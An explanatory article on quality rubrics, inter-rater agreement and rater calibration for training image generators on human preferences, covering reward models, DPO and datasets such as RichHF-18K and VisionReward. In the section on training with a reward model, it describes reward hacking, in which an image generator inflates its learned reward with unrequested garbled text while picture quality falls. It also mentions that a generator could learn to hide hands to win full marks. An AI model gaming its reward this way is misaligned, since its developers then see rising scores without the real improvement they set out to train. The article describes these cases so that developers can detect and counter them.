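# Quality rubrics for rating AI-generated images, and why agreement between raters matters for training on human preferences

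## How people's ratings train an image generator

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers build one in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns what things look like and which words go with them from a very large collection of captioned images. During post-training, developers adjust the model until people judge its pictures better, and much of the evidence they use comes from people saying which pictures they prefer. A quality rubric is a written set of criteria, with scales and examples, that every rater applies when judging pictures. Inter-rater agreement is how often raters working separately give the same verdict on the same picture. Both matter because developers train one model on the pooled opinions of many people.

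OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported that the company's image tools produced 4 billion images a week.

### What pretraining leaves out

The dominant design for image generators is the diffusion model, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Training adds random noise to a real image in small steps and teaches a neural network to predict the noise in the noisy image. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt at each step.

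Throughout pretraining, the training measure is how well the network predicts noise on the images in the collection. A badly framed snapshot counts as much as a magazine cover. An extra finger covers few pixels, so it probably adds little to the network's error, although a person spots it at once. The measure also doesn't include which of two plausible pictures someone would pick. Hu and colleagues therefore treat pretraining on web data as a strong foundation that does not guarantee pictures people like.

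*Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available image generator, before and after further training against HPSv3, a program that predicts which pictures people prefer. Given the same prompts and starting noise, the original model failed to produce the storefront lettering requested in one prompt and a clear brown giraffe in another, while the trained model produced both. The average score on ImageReward, a second preference predictor not used in the training, rose from −0.54 to −0.18. Because ImageReward is also a program, this rise is only indirect evidence of what human viewers would say.

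### One judgement becomes a preference pair

Suppose the prompt is "a giraffe outside a bakery, with a sign that reads OPEN". The generator makes two images from different starting noise. In image 1, the giraffe is well drawn but the sign reads OPNE. In image 2, the sign is right but the giraffe has a fifth leg. A rater picks image 2. The developer stores the prompt with the chosen and rejected images. This record is called a preference pair.

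The record does not include the rater's reason for choosing an image. A rater who cares about spelling and a rater who likes the light in image 2 would both choose image 2, so their records are identical. A rater who cares about anatomy would choose the other image.

The developer could instead have asked for an absolute score, where the rater looks at one picture alone and gives it, say, a number from 1 to 5. Such scores can show that both giraffe pictures are poor, which a choice between them cannot. But the rater has to know what a 4 means, and two people who would rank a hundred pictures in the same order can still give them different numbers. A pairwise choice needs no scale, but the better of two bad pictures goes into the dataset as a winner.

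Each yes/no check tests one narrow point. Most people would agree on the answer to "Does the sign read OPEN?" whatever they think of the picture, but a picture can pass every check and still be ugly. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had a language model break 10,000 prompts into 182,000 questions about whether the requested content was present. An AI judge answered the questions, and each picture's score was the share of applicable questions answered "yes". They added the checks because pairwise votes had hardly reflected some things, such as whether a picture contained every object in the prompt.

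### From pairs to a reward model

A pile of preference pairs covers only the pictures that raters saw. To judge new ones, a developer can train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a picture and returns a single number, the reward. The link between rewards and votes is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *FestDPO*, state it in its standard form. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of two images for the same prompt, then

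$$P(\text{image 1 beats image 2}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. With a reward gap of 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 gives about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters: adding ten to both rewards changes nothing.

The developer can observe only the votes, so training uses the formula in reverse to infer the rewards from them. The network begins with roughly arbitrary rewards, and training adjusts them to make the actual votes as probable as possible. The penalty for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to it. If the network's reward for image 2 is one point higher than for image 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks image 2 and 1.31 when the rater picks image 1. The correction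 is also larger when the rater picks image 1.

Over many votes on similar pictures, the gap settles where the predicted percentages match the real ones. If 73 raters in 100 prefer image 2, the gap ends up near 1. If raters split evenly, it ends up near 0, whether they split because the two pictures are hard to tell apart or because half of them love what the other half dislike.

Hu and colleagues object to a related assumption of the Bradley-Terry model, that preferences are transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. A group can break this rule even when each member obeys it. Suppose one rater ranks three pictures A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit to those votes gives all three pictures the same reward, so it predicts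 even odds for every pair, although two-thirds of the raters agree on each one. The argument shows that such loops are possible, but how often they occur in real image votes is an empirical question.

Ban and colleagues, most of whom work at Arena, built one of the larger reward models of this kind. Arena runs a public website where visitors compare AI models and vote. After filtering out careless voters and low-quality prompts, the team used about 5 million pairwise votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. Their reward model was a 27-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, with one added layer that outputs the reward. The dataset behind ImageReward, an earlier reward model from 2023, had 137,000 comparisons, according to *SAIL* (2026).

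### From the reward model to a better generator

The reward model can now score pictures in place of the raters, and reinforcement learning uses those scores to change the generator. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures and the reward model scores them. The update then makes the generator more likely to produce pictures like the high scorers and less likely to produce pictures like the low scorers. The cycle repeats with new pictures that no person has looked at. The whole procedure, from human votes to updated generator, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

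The reward model is only an approximation of the raters, so the standard objective, as Lee and colleagues write it, has a brake:

$$\text{expected reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the original generator}$$

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without some restraint, the generator can drift towards pictures that the reward model overrates. Ban and colleagues saw this when they trained FLUX.2-dev, an open-weight generator, on a preference reward alone. The reward kept climbing while the quality of the pictures levelled off and then fell. To counter this problem, called reward hacking, they combined the preference reward with yes/no checks and with detectors for known ways of inflating the reward, such as filling the picture with unrequested,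 garbled text.

With the combined reward, the trained FLUX.2-dev scored 1202 in blind votes on Arena, against 1133 for the original. These are Elo ratings, which use the same logistic curve as Bradley-Terry in different units. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, so a Bradley-Terry gap of 1 is about 174 points. The 69-point gain therefore means that voters would choose the trained model's picture over the original's about 60% of the time. The same recipe added only about 20 points to Ideogram-4, a stronger starting model, which is roughly a 53% win rate. Because the recipe mixes several rewards, neither figure measures the effect of the human votes alone.

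### Using the pairs directly

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same preference pairs but skips the separate reward model. For the objective above, the ideal generator makes each picture with its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A picture's reward can therefore be calculated by comparing its probabilities under the ideal and original generators. If the ideal generator makes a picture much more often than the original did, that picture must have had a high reward. The rescaling adds a constant that is the same for every picture from one prompt, and it cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards.

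So the developer keeps a frozen copy of the original generator and trains a second copy on the pairs. In the giraffe example, training makes image 2 more likely relative to image 1 than it was in the frozen copy, by raising the probability of image 2, lowering that of image 1, or both. The change in each image's log-probability from the frozen copy, multiplied by $\beta$, serves as its reward. If image 2's reward is 1 higher than image 1's, this implies a 73% probability that the rater chooses image 2, just as it would with a reward model.

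Diffusion models complicate this because the exact probability that one will make a particular picture is hard to compute. Hu and colleagues describe the usual substitute, which comes from the 2023 method Diffusion-DPO. It adds noise to both pictures and compares how well the copy being trained and the frozen copy predict that noise. Training then improves the predictions, relative to the frozen copy's, more for the chosen picture than for the rejected one.

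*Lens* (2026), a report on an efficiently trained image model, describes DPO-style methods as simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning. But in its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of image pairs, which may look less and less like the generator's current output, whereas reinforcement learning keeps scoring new images. A developer can also use both in turn, as Lee, Millon and colleagues did with one set of preference data in *Krea 2 Technical Report*. Both methods treat a rater's choice as a statement that the chosen image has the higher reward.

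### Ranking models and training them

People also choose between pictures to rank finished models. On a blind-vote site, voters see two pictures made from the same prompt, without the makers' names, and pick one. The site turns the votes into ratings. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a digest of Arena's tables by the Chinese news site IT之家, listed OpenAI models in the first four places for image generation in the week of 23 to 29 November 2026. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led with 1430, followed by GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst with 1414, GPT Image 2.5 Flare with 1397 and GPT Image 2 with 1382. Microsoft's MAI Image 2.7 came fifth with 1378. With a 16-point lead, the first model would be expected to win about 52% of votes against the second. In the art category, the same two models were four points apart (Arena, 2026).

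Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, a rival blind-vote ranking, also places GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst first, with a score of 1195, but does not yet include the 2.6 models. The two sites' scores are not comparable, since Artificial Analysis sets FLUX.2-dev at 1000 and Arena puts it at about 1133. The leader's margin over FLUX.2-dev also differs, at 195 points on Artificial Analysis and nearly 300 on Arena. Different prompts, voters, quality settings or methods of calculation could each explain that difference.

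A single vote has little effect on an image generator's ranking. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst's rating is based on 83,564 votes and has a margin of error of 5 points, so one distracted visitor hardly matters. Ranking also doesn't require knowing why a particular picture won. A reward model, however, has to learn from individual pairs which features made one picture better than the other. A pair that one visitor created with one prompt presumably has only that visitor's vote, so there are no other votes on that pair to offset a mistake.

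Ban and colleagues trained the reward model on votes from Arena, and later votes on the same site favoured the new generator. This is a fair test of whether the training worked, because the voters did not know which model had made each picture. It is a weaker test of whether the pictures improved by any other standard, because Arena's visitors decide for themselves what "better" means. A professional illustrator, or a rater using a rubric, might have chosen differently on many of those 5 million pairs, and the reward model would then have learned different rewards. The reward model gives each picture one score, regardless of who is looking, so it cannot represent such disagreements.

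## What a quality rubric asks that taste does not

A person comparing two pictures can say which one they like or which one better meets a standard, and the two answers may differ. Someone may love a photograph of two red mugs and still report that the prompt specified three. The first answer is a matter of taste, meaning what a particular person likes, and can hardly be wrong. Anyone can check the second against the written criteria and may find that it is wrong. Arena's visitors answer something close to the question of which picture they like.

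*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction for labelled text. In descriptive annotation, the dataset works like a survey of what people believe. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies one belief, which the dataset's makers have written down as guidelines. A researcher studying how opinions vary needs descriptive labels, while a company that wants a model to apply its content policy needs prescriptive ones. The paper criticizes datasets whose makers never chose between the two, because the resulting labels neither record the range of opinion properly nor follow a consistent rule.

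They tested the difference on hate speech, on which opinions vary widely. Sixty people, in three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to answer whether it met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the question about criteria with only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.20 for personal views, 0.78 with the detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition.

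So changing the question had an effect only when the detailed guidelines came with it. The control group and the personal-views group also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about, which suggests that people with little guidance fell back on their own opinions. An image rater told only to pick the "higher-quality" picture probably does the same, although the size of the effect could be quite different for pictures.

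### Whose standard a rubric carries

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three accounts of what raters' judgements are for. These accounts help in thinking about whose standard a rubric sets out.

On the extension account, raters stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every output. A rater should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they disagree with.

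On the evidence account, raters give designers information they lack. This may be a fact, as when someone who reads Japanese points out that the lettering on a shop sign is nonsense. It may also be what some population likes or finds offensive, in which case the raters work like the sample in an opinion poll. Designers would be wrong to ignore either kind of evidence.

On the authority account, raters have some right to decide how the system behaves, and the designers should follow the raters' verdict even when they disagree with it. Coyne doubts that a single rater could have this right, but a random or representative group might, provided the designers had agreed to be bound by its verdict.

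A rubric that a developer writes and enforces fits the extension account best. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledged this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained with RLHF. They listed several groups whose preferences had shaped the model, including the raters, OpenAI's customers and themselves: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and chose the roughly 40 raters partly by how often candidates agreed with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff of 75%. They did not claim that they, the raters or the customers were the right people to set the standard.

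Coyne has no objection to this kind of screening if the purpose is extension. It makes no sense if the raters are supposed to have authority, because it removes the people whose independent views would give the group its standing. Vague instructions cause a different problem. A rater told only that outputs should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, personal judgement or the views of the wider community. Different raters may then answer different questions, which Coyne suggests partly explains why agreement is often low.

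The accounts can overlap when an image developer wants, above all, pictures that its customers will like. Extending the developer's preferences then means estimating the customers' preferences, and Coyne accepts that such a developer should choose raters who are good at that. The developer's rubric can also fail by its author's own standard. If it marks film grain as a fault and most customers like film grain, raters who follow it carefully will produce labels that the developer doesn't want.

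Coyne advises splitting annotation into separate dimensions and deciding what role raters play in each. Coyne's examples come from language models, but the advice carries over to images fairly easily. The number of mugs in a picture is a fact, so raters supply evidence about it. Coyne thinks the designers' own preference can reasonably settle a chatbot's tone, and a company's house style for illustrations looks similar. Whether a generator should depict a living politician in a humiliating scene is closer to the political questions on which Coyne would give a representative public the final say.

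### The parts of a rubric

A rubric for generated images usually needs criteria along these lines:

- **Prompt adherence:** the requested objects, numbers, colours, actions and positions are all there.
- **Legible text:** any lettering is readable and correctly spelled.
- **Anatomy and structure:** bodies and objects are put together properly, with five fingers on a hand and a handle joined to its mug.
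- **Artifacts:** the picture is free of smears, seams and other visible faults of generation.
- **Aesthetics:** the composition, colour and light are good.

A rater can check most of prompt adherence, and any lettering that the prompt specifies, by reading the prompt and looking at the picture. To rate anatomy, the rater has to compare the picture with the real world and then with the prompt, which may specify a goddess with six arms. Under the guidelines for RichHF-18K, a dataset described below, distorted bodies, distorted objects and misspelled text are not faults when the prompt specifies them. The guidelines' rule on blur is harder to apply. It allows focus on one part of a picture, so the rater has to judge whether blur is excessive and detracts from the image. Aesthetics is almost entirely a matter of judgement, and prompt adherence can require judgement too, since a prompt such as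 "a cosy café" gives the rater nothing to count. Agreement between raters therefore has to be measured for each criterion.

Each criterion needs a scale, which can be yes or no, a number from 1 to 5, or a list of described grades. An anchor is a description or example image that defines one point on the scale, such as "3: one requested item is missing or wrongly counted." Without that anchor, if a requested mug is missing, one rater might give the image a 4 because nearly everything is there, and another might give it a 1 because it doesn't match the request.

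Some criteria don't apply to some pictures, so the rubric needs a "not relevant" option. For example, scoring a picture of a mountain zero for hands would penalise it unfairly. Giving full marks whenever no hands are visible could teach a generator trained on the scores to hide people's hands. A simple remedy is to leave the criterion out and average the scores for the rest.

Criteria also conflict, so the rubric has to rank them. Ouyang and colleagues changed their ranking between training and final evaluation. Raters who labelled the training data put helpfulness to the user first, while raters in the final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

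Finally, a rubric needs a rule for combining the criteria into an overall verdict. The rule can be a weighted average, a strict order in which later criteria only break ties, or a requirement that the winner be at least as good on every criterion. A rubric can also let raters choose an overall score freely after scoring each criterion, but then each rater weighs the criteria in their own way.

### Three red mugs

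In an invented example, the prompt is "three red mugs under a sign reading OPEN LATE". Image A has three red mugs and a correct sign, but the light is dull and the composition is like a catalogue photo. Image B is beautiful, with warm light and steam rising past a correct sign, but it has only two mugs. A rater scores both from 1 to 5, using the anchor above for the missing mug.

| Criterion | Image A | Image B | Prompt-first weights | Equal weights |
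|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt adherence | 5 | 3 | 40% | 20% |
| Legible text | 5 | 5 | 20% | 20% |
| Anatomy and structure | 5 | 5 | 15% | 20% |
| Artifacts | 4 | 4 | 10% | 20% |
| Aesthetics | 2 | 5 | 15% | 20% |

With the prompt-first weights, image A scores 4.45 and image B scores 4.10. With equal weights, image A scores 4.20 and image B scores 4.40, so the verdict reverses although the rater hasn't changed a single score. The pictures differ on only two criteria. If $w_p$ is the weight on prompt adherence and $w_a$ the weight on aesthetics, then

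$$\text{score of A} - \text{score of B} = 2w_p - 3w_a$$

and image A wins only when prompt adherence has more than one and a half times the weight of aesthetics. Equal weights may look neutral, but here they put the light ahead of the missing mug.

The anchor can also change which image wins. With equal weights, the images would tie at 4.20 if the anchor set the score for a wrong count at 2 instead of 3, and image A would win if it set the score at 1.

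Other verdict rules give different results. If prompt adherence comes first and everything else only breaks ties, image A wins however lovely image B is. If the winner has to be at least as good on every criterion, neither image wins and the developer discards the pair. A rater who picks a favourite may well choose image B. All of these raters can see that a mug is missing, but training on a preference for A would push a generator in the opposite direction from training on a preference for B.

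### Marked regions and words: RichHF-18K

In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2024) built RichHF-18K, a dataset in which raters recorded both where an image went wrong and how badly. The images, about 18,000 and mostly photorealistic, came from Pick-a-Pic, an earlier collection in which users of a web application chose between generated images.

The rater first read the prompt and examined the picture, then clicked on each spot that looked implausible, such as a hand with too many fingers, and each spot that didn't match the prompt. Each click marked a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height, so a few clicks could cover a large fault. Next, the rater clicked on the words in the prompt that were missing from the picture or shown incorrectly. The rater then scored the picture from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match with the prompt,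 aesthetics and overall quality. The scores came last because the researchers wanted raters to base them on the faults they had just marked.

The supplement to the 2023 version of *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* describes guidelines in which each definition came with 4 to 10 examples. The definitions of mismatch also included instructions on what to click. If an object was missing, the rater clicked its word in the prompt. If an object had the wrong colour, the rater clicked both the colour word and the object. All 27 raters went through training and calibration before they began. The work took about 3,000 hours, or a little over three minutes per rater per image, with three raters for each image.

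The researchers averaged the three raters' scores, used a majority vote for each word, and averaged the marked areas into a heatmap, which is brightest where most raters saw a fault. The three raters gave identical scores to about 25% of images and scores within one point of each other to about 85%. Raters marked faces and hands more than they needed to. The team thought people naturally look harder at these parts, and gave raters frequent feedback to make them less fussy. A written definition of a fault evidently doesn't settle how closely raters should look for one.

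Liang and colleagues then trained a model to predict all of this feedback. On new images, the better of its two versions reached a correlation of 0.69 with the raters' plausibility scores and 0.61 with their aesthetics scores, where 1 is perfect. The correlation was only 0.49 for match with the prompt, even though people can check this criterion most directly. The model also found only about a third of the words that raters had marked. The researchers attribute some of the difficulty to noisy labels, since it is unclear where on a picture to mark something that isn't there.

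PickScore, a reward model trained on the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users, gave scores that had a correlation of 0.01 with the raters' plausibility scores and 0.35 with their scores for match with the prompt. The first figure probably overstates how badly PickScore misses flaws such as distorted hands and floating lamps, because the correlation mixes pictures from many prompts. PickScore learned to compare pictures made from the same prompt, and such training does not make scores comparable between prompts.

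The predictions were still good enough to improve a generator. The team used Muse, a Google model with a different design from the ones that made the rated images. Muse made eight pictures for each of 12,564 prompts, and the team fine-tuned it on the picture with the highest predicted plausibility for each prompt, if its score passed a threshold. Six people then compared the old and new versions on 100 fresh prompts without knowing which was which. They judged the new version's picture more plausible in 52% of cases, less plausible in 17% and about the same in the rest. They rated only plausibility, so the comparison didn't measure whether they liked the new pictures more. The team also used the heatmaps to have Muse repaint only the faulty region of a picture, which an overall score can't locate.

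Later work has moved away from marking regions by hand. *RPO* (2025), which describes a way to fine-tune image generators, starts from critiques written by an AI model. To compare types of feedback, *RPO* used GPT-4o to turn each type into editing instructions, applied the edits with an image-editing tool called ControlNet, and scored the new pictures with several reward models. Based on the results, it chose critiques from a model called LLaVA-Critic over RichHF-18K's heatmaps and marked words. The test measured how useful the feedback was for editing, as judged by the reward models, so a heatmap could still be the more accurate record of what people saw.

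### Sixty-one questions and their weights: VisionReward

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept human raters but replaced the handful of scores with a checklist. For images, the checklist has 61 yes/no questions on 18 topics, such as clarity or hands, grouped into five dimensions: match with the prompt, composition, quality, fidelity, and safety and emotion.

Raters picked a grade for each topic, and the researchers converted the grades into answers to the 61 questions. Clarity has five grades, from "very clear" to "completely blurry". A grade of "clear" becomes a no to whether the image is very clear, and a yes to whether it is clear, not blurry and not completely blurry. Hands also have five grades, plus an option for images without hands, in which case the hand questions don't count.

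A specialist company trained the raters, selected the qualified ones and inspected their work. The guidelines gave more than ten examples for each judgement. The raters gave 3 million answers about 48,000 images, and their yes/no answers were consistent 89% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates their agreement, because two people who pick neighbouring grades for clarity still give the same answer to three of the four clarity questions.

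The researchers trained a model that reads images and text to answer the questions itself. The reward is then a weighted sum:

$$R = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the answer to question $i$ is yes and 0 if it is no, and $w_i$ is the question's weight. The designers fitted the weights to 44,000 preference pairs from two older datasets, so that they best predicted which picture people had chosen. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the reward restricted to a weighted sum of checklist answers. In Coyne's terms, the questions extend the judgement of the designers who chose them, while the weights are evidence about a population's preferences because they were fitted to other people's choices.

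The appendix to the 2024 version of *VisionReward* lists every weight, along with how often the trained model's answers matched the human ones on 1,209 test images. This is a selection:

| Question | Weight | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image show what the prompt describes? | 2.354 | not given |
| Is the image not empty? | 0.583 | 99.7% |
| Is the image not monotonous? | 0.211 | 77.0% |
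| Is the main subject prominent? | 0.131 | 86.3% |
| Are the human hands perfect? | 0.072 | 90.2% |
| Are the colours beautiful? | 0.000 | 65.8% |
| Are the human hands essentially correct? | 0.000 | 25.8% |

The logistic curve turns these weights into probabilities. If two pictures get the same answers except that only one has perfect hands, the formula gives that one a 52% chance of being chosen. If the only difference is that one shows what the prompt describes, its chance is 91%. A separate program called VQAScore answers the prompt question with a graded estimate, so most pairs will differ by less than the full 2.354. Matching the prompt still dominates. In the mugs example, image A would probably score higher if VQAScore detected the missing mug.

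Pictures with beautiful colours did tend to win, with a correlation of 0.115, so the zero weight doesn't mean that people don't care about them. The questions overlap, and "beautiful" may add nothing once the formula includes whether colours are bright and not ugly. The researchers also set any negative weight to zero, so this weight may originally have been negative. Another problem is that people can answer whether hands are essentially correct, but the trained model got it wrong about three times in four, so this sensible criterion was of no use in the automatic score.

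The checklist predicted people's choices between images about as well as simpler reward models did. On HPDv2, one of the two datasets that supplied pairs for setting its weights, it was right 81.7% of the time, against 83.3% for HPSv2, a single-score model trained on votes from the same dataset. On the team's own test, with ties left out, it was right 59.5% of the time, against 57.6% for PickScore. That test had 500 pairs, so the lead is ten pairs at most and could be due to chance. The checklist's advantage was much clearer for video. For images, its main benefit is that a developer can see which answers produced a score. Re-weighting it also takes little data. With 200 preference pairs it reached 77.6% accuracy on HPDv2, and the gains stopped at about 4,000 pairs.

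Xu and colleagues also used the separate dimensions to choose training pairs for DPO. A pair qualifies only if one picture scores at least as well as the other on every dimension, a rule that would discard the two mug pictures. They tested the rule on a video generator. Ordinary DPO, with pairs chosen by total score, raised the total from 4.30 to 4.52 but lowered the score for matching the prompt. With the stricter rule, the total rose to 4.57 and the score for matching the prompt also improved. VisionReward did the scoring in both cases, so the test shows that the rule keeps a gain on one criterion from offsetting a loss on another, but it is weaker evidence that viewers would notice the difference.

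For images, they trained SDXL, an open generator, on 760,000 pairs that passed the rule. In a comparison by five human raters, this version beat versions trained on a similar number of pairs labelled by HPSv2 or by Pick-a-Pic's users. On automatic measures, its lead over the HPSv2 version was tiny (22.61 against 22.58 on PickScore), but HPSv2 itself gave a higher score to the version trained on its own labels.

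### Does finer feedback train a better reward model?

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model learns more from twelve answers about a picture than from one. They concluded that the added value of finer feedback is "highly conditional". Several of them, including Collins, had also worked on RichHF-18K.

Nine people rated each of about 5,000 images from 1 to 4 for how well it would serve a particular purpose, such as a phone background or a T-shirt. The reward models were trained to predict the average of the nine ratings. One predicted it directly. Others, much like VisionReward, first predicted finer attributes, then combined those with a linear formula. Eight attributes described the image, for instance whether it was distorted, bright, chaotic or funny. Four described how well the image matched the prompt's objects, adjectives, actions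 and relations.

The model trained directly on overall ratings predicted people's ratings of new images better than the twelve-attribute model did, and it needed only one label per image. Each model then picked its favourites from a set of generated images, and people compared the picks. They preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the twelve-attribute model's 24.9%, and were unsure about half the time. The direct model had almost no advantage in this second test, but the more detailed feedback didn't improve results in either one.

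People also often couldn't judge individual attributes. They were unsure which picture was more distorted in 31% of cases, which was more visually compelling in 64%, and which was funnier in 99%. An overall comparison took 53 seconds on average, while judging all eight image attributes took 186 seconds.

In a second experiment, the team knew which attributes mattered because they had invented the standard themselves. It was a short decision tree that rated images good or bad according to whether they were photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model that learned those three attributes beat one trained only on the good-or-bad verdicts. Adding the other five attributes helped little, and a model that learned only those five irrelevant attributes did far worse than the rest.

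The study's main weakness is that AI models scored the attributes used as finer feedback in both experiments, and the team did not check how closely those scores matched human judgement. The first experiment may therefore have tested the effect of poor labels as much as that of more detailed ones. Averaging ratings that people gave for different purposes could also have made the training target less clear, since an image that works well on a T-shirt may work badly on a slide.

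Xu and colleagues had human raters answer their questions and found that, on a video test, accuracy rose as they added questions. On still images, their long checklist performed about as well as models that had learned from votes alone. Together, the two studies favour a short rubric whose criteria strongly affect the verdict over a long one that covers everything a picture could be. A developer writing a rubric has the advantage of deciding what should count, whereas Collins and colleagues, in their first experiment, had to guess what people were thinking about when they rated a picture.

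## How independent raters are calibrated

Rater calibration means training and checking raters until they apply the rubric in the same way, so that their labels are consistent. Raters may interpret even a simple criterion differently. For example, they may disagree about whether "One requested item is missing or wrongly counted" applies to a picture of three mugs when one is almost hidden behind a teapot. Much of the work is finding such cases before raters start on the images that a model will learn from.

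### The calibration cycle

The developer first has to choose raters. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how candidates from a professional annotation company studied written instructions and examples, then took a test. The researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them and with the majority of raters, and did not hire those who scored low. In *EVALALIGN*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) needed human scores to train an automatic judge of generated images. They chose 10 raters from 29 candidates by testing them on ten qualities, including attention to detail and tolerance for disturbing pictures.

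Short entry tests let some weak raters through. Raters for *TIQA* (2026), a dataset about the quality of lettering in generated images, had to get at least 8 of 10 practice items right. A rater who gets 90% of items right on average would pass such a test about 93% of the time, but one who averages only 60% would pass about 17% of the time.

The next step is to teach raters the rubric, mostly through anchors, or worked examples. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, gave raters three for each kind of risk: a clearly safe reply, a clearly unsafe one and a borderline one. The borderline example probably teaches the most, because most people can judge the other two without help. Raters also need to see what to do when criteria conflict. The ImageReward instructions usually rank fidelity, meaning that objects look as they should, above match with the prompt. They make an exception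 for an image that matches the prompt clearly better and is only slightly worse in other ways. Because "clearly" and "slightly" are vague, the instructions include three worked comparisons.

Every rater then scores the same small set of images alone as a pilot. The developer compares the scores criterion by criterion, and the raters meet to discuss the largest gaps. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of chatbot advice, two raters scored 10 replies on scales from 0 to 3 and discussed every difference of two points or more.

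The discussion has to establish why the scores differ. Suppose one rater gave the picture with the hidden mug a 5 for prompt adherence and another gave it a 3. The second rater may have missed the mug, in which case someone can point it out. Or both may have seen it, but the second thinks a mostly hidden mug doesn't count. In that case, the rubric has a gap, and the developer must write a rule to fill it. If the second rater gave a 3 because the picture is drab, they scored the wrong criterion.

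New rules that raters agree on during calibration belong in the rubric. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters scored five recorded conversations, met with a moderator to settle what the rubric meant, and then scored the main batch. They kept only informal notes of what they had agreed and left the rubric's anchors unchanged. That may be enough for a fixed panel of three, but a rater who joined later would have had only the old wording.

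Raters sometimes disagree because the prompt is ambiguous. *KnowVis* (2026), a test of whether image generators get facts right, includes examples of prompts rejected for this reason. One was for "the most reasonable posture" of a person moving freely in the Dead Sea, which could be floating, swimming or standing. Another was for clock faces for Tokyo and Los Angeles in the morning, without specifying which city's morning. Training raters to agree on such images would mean inventing an answer, so it is better to rewrite or drop the prompt.

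After revising the rubric, the developer runs another pilot. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026), a guide to labelling text, says two rounds are usually enough, but advises more if agreement stays low. Tan and colleagues ran nine rounds on 50 images. After each round, they calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, and met with the raters to explain the standard again. Kappa was 0.681 in the last round. They seem to have used the same 50 images throughout, so some of that agreement may have come from raters remembering earlier discussions. Fresh images would have been a better test of whether the raters had learned the standard.

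A developer who repeats rounds until agreement reaches a target will also sometimes stop at a lucky result, because agreement on a small pilot varies by chance. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) avoided this by fixing the procedure in advance. Two raters agreed on 65.0% of cases for one criterion before the single planned meeting and 74.2% after it, and they ran no further rounds.

Once the raters are working alone, the developer can use a gold set to check whether they are still applying the rubric. The developer mixes these items, which have agreed reference answers, into the ordinary work, where raters can't recognise them. *TIQA* put control questions into every batch and accepted a batch only if the rater answered a control question in it correctly. The 50 raters for *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), a dataset of choices between images, also faced spot tests after they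 were hired and worked alongside 7 quality checkers.

Other projects inspect finished work. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a test of AI-generated video, rechecked 20% of each batch and gave the whole batch to another rater if more than 10% of the checked answers were wrong. If 20 answers are checked, three errors are enough to reassign the batch. This rule would reassign about 79% of batches from a rater who is wrong 20% of the time, and would wrongly reassign about 8% from one who is wrong 5% of the time. For ImageReward, inspectors double-checked every annotation and sent invalid ones to other raters. However, an inspector who sees the rater's answer first may go along with it. Fixing a reference answer beforehand avoids this problem.

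Tan and colleagues needed such checks even after nine pilots. Four experts inspected a random sample of 1,000 images when the work was 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% complete. In the first check 423 annotations failed, in the second 112 failed, and in the last two none did. If each check covered 1,000 images, as the description suggests, about 42% of the early work did not meet the experts' standard. The raters already agreed fairly well with one another by then, so they may have shared an interpretation of the guidelines that differed from the experts'.

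### Discussion first, then separate work

Raters discuss practice images so that they learn the same rule. If they also discuss the live images, the developer can no longer tell whether they would have reached the same answers alone.

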